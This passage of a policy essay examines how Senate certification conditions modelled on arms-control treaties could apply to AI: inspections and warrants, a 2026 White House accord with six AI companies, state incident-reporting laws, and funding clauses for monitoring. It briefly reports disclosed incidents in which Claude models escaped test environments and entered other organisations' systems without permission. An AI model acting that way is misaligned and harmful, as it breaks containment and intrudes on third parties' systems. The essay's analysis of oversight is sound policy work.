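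Condition 18 required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. For AI, a "sample" might be a saved copy of a model, a portion of its training data or a record of the chips' activity. Confidential computing would fit this rule, since only the test results would have to leave the country. Inspectors who wanted to repeat part of a training run would have more difficulty, because they would have to do it in the United States using computers they trusted.

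Other governments would probably demand the same protection. American officials would then have to analyse China's evidence in China, with whatever equipment China allowed them to bring. A rule that reassured American companies could therefore make it harder for the president to certify foreign compliance, and senators would need to decide which they cared about more.

Under Condition 28, if the owner of a declared chemical plant refuses a routine inspection, officials must first obtain an administrative search warrant from a magistrate judge. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause and a specific description of the place and what they want to seize.

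The first kind should work for declared data centres. The second could fail when it was needed, because a foreign government might base its accusation on secret intelligence that it would never show an American judge. The company that owns a data centre might also agree to an inspection while the one renting its chips refused. And a developer could delete records during the legal dispute. Congress could address this by requiring companies to preserve their records from the moment an inspection request arrived, without requiring them to let anyone in.

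### Certification without a treaty

The United States has no AI treaty to which the Senate could attach a certification condition. But it has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump and six American companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should, under the accord, have internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the arrangement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe the commitments as voluntary. Trump told reporters they were morally binding.

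The accord has no resolution of ratification, so nobody is required to certify anything about it to the Senate. The reporting law for international agreements, 1 U.S.C. 112b, does not cover it either. Under that law, the State Department sends Congress the texts of agreements and arrangements with foreign governments, international organisations or other foreign bodies, whereas the accord is between the White House and American companies. If Trump reached a similar understanding with China, the law could oblige the State Department to hand over the text and explain the legal authority for it, but would not require it to report whether China complied.

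Congress would have to create such a duty by statute, perhaps in the annual defence authorisation act. The companies accept in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

A certification under such a statute would at first provide little information. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They promised minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have board committees review compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In February 2027 the president might truthfully certify that all six companies had hired an auditor, without knowing whether any auditor had found a serious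 problem.

Information about incidents would be more useful than information about whether companies met the accord's deadlines. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed their own incidents. A company could meet every deadline and still have such incidents, so a statute should require that they be reported separately.

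State laws already require some of this information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, but not until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because these are legal duties, they give a president firmer evidence than the accord's promises do.

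But the evidence has gaps. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer. The three laws also focus on how developers manage risk, so their reports would not account for every chip in a data centre. Most importantly, the reports would mainly help the president certify American companies' compliance, while the Senate's conditions have mostly concerned the other side. A Chinese developer that does no business in California, New York or Illinois has no reason to file there. American reports could still help officials estimate what a given number of foreign chips might achieve.

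### Votes, money and the risk of an exit

A condition could win votes for a treaty, because some senators will support one only if they expect to be told how it is working, as Kerry suggested of two Republicans who voted for New START. A condition on AI could also reassure senators who want a treaty but doubt that anyone can verify it, because the president would have to vouch for American monitoring before the treaty took effect.

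A condition can also create pressure for funding. Under Condition 9 on New START, if Congress provided less than the president's ten-year plan for the nuclear arsenal required, the president had 60 days to report how to remedy the shortfall and whether the treaty was still in the national interest. The Senate could write the same clause for AI monitoring, with a plan for the chip records, power measurements and trained inspectors that verification still lacks. The clause couldn't appropriate money, but it would make a shortage of inspectors harder to overlook. This is probably the most useful single addition to the draft, since better monitoring would also make the other reports more accurate.

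Opponents could use the same process to demand certainty that no president can offer. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. In 1997 the Senate declared that the Chemical Weapons Convention serves American interests only if every party is in "strict compliance". If the Senate applied that standard to the AI treaty, one hidden cabinet of chips anywhere in the world would be grounds for saying that the treaty no longer serves American interests. A tight rule may be worth having because it makes large violations harder, but the president should not have to certify that nobody has broken it.

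The worry about an exit is weaker, because a president who wants to leave a treaty can usually give notice without any finding from a compliance report. The draft would add little to that power. But it would give opponents in the Senate a vote they could use to embarrass a president who wanted to stay. To limit this, the draft reserves notices for blocked inspections and militarily significant violations, so a dispute over a late form would not lead to a vote.

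Supporters would also have to defend the wording on the Senate floor, because a simple majority can change a term. If senators replaced "the duty to declare data centres" with "every limit in the treaty", the president would have to certify effective monitoring of the compute cap before ratifying. No president could honestly certify this yet, so the amendment would block the treaty even if 67 senators then voted for it. With all 100 senators voting, 33 opponents would need at least 18 of the treaty's supporters to pass such a change, and some might agree because it sounded stricter.
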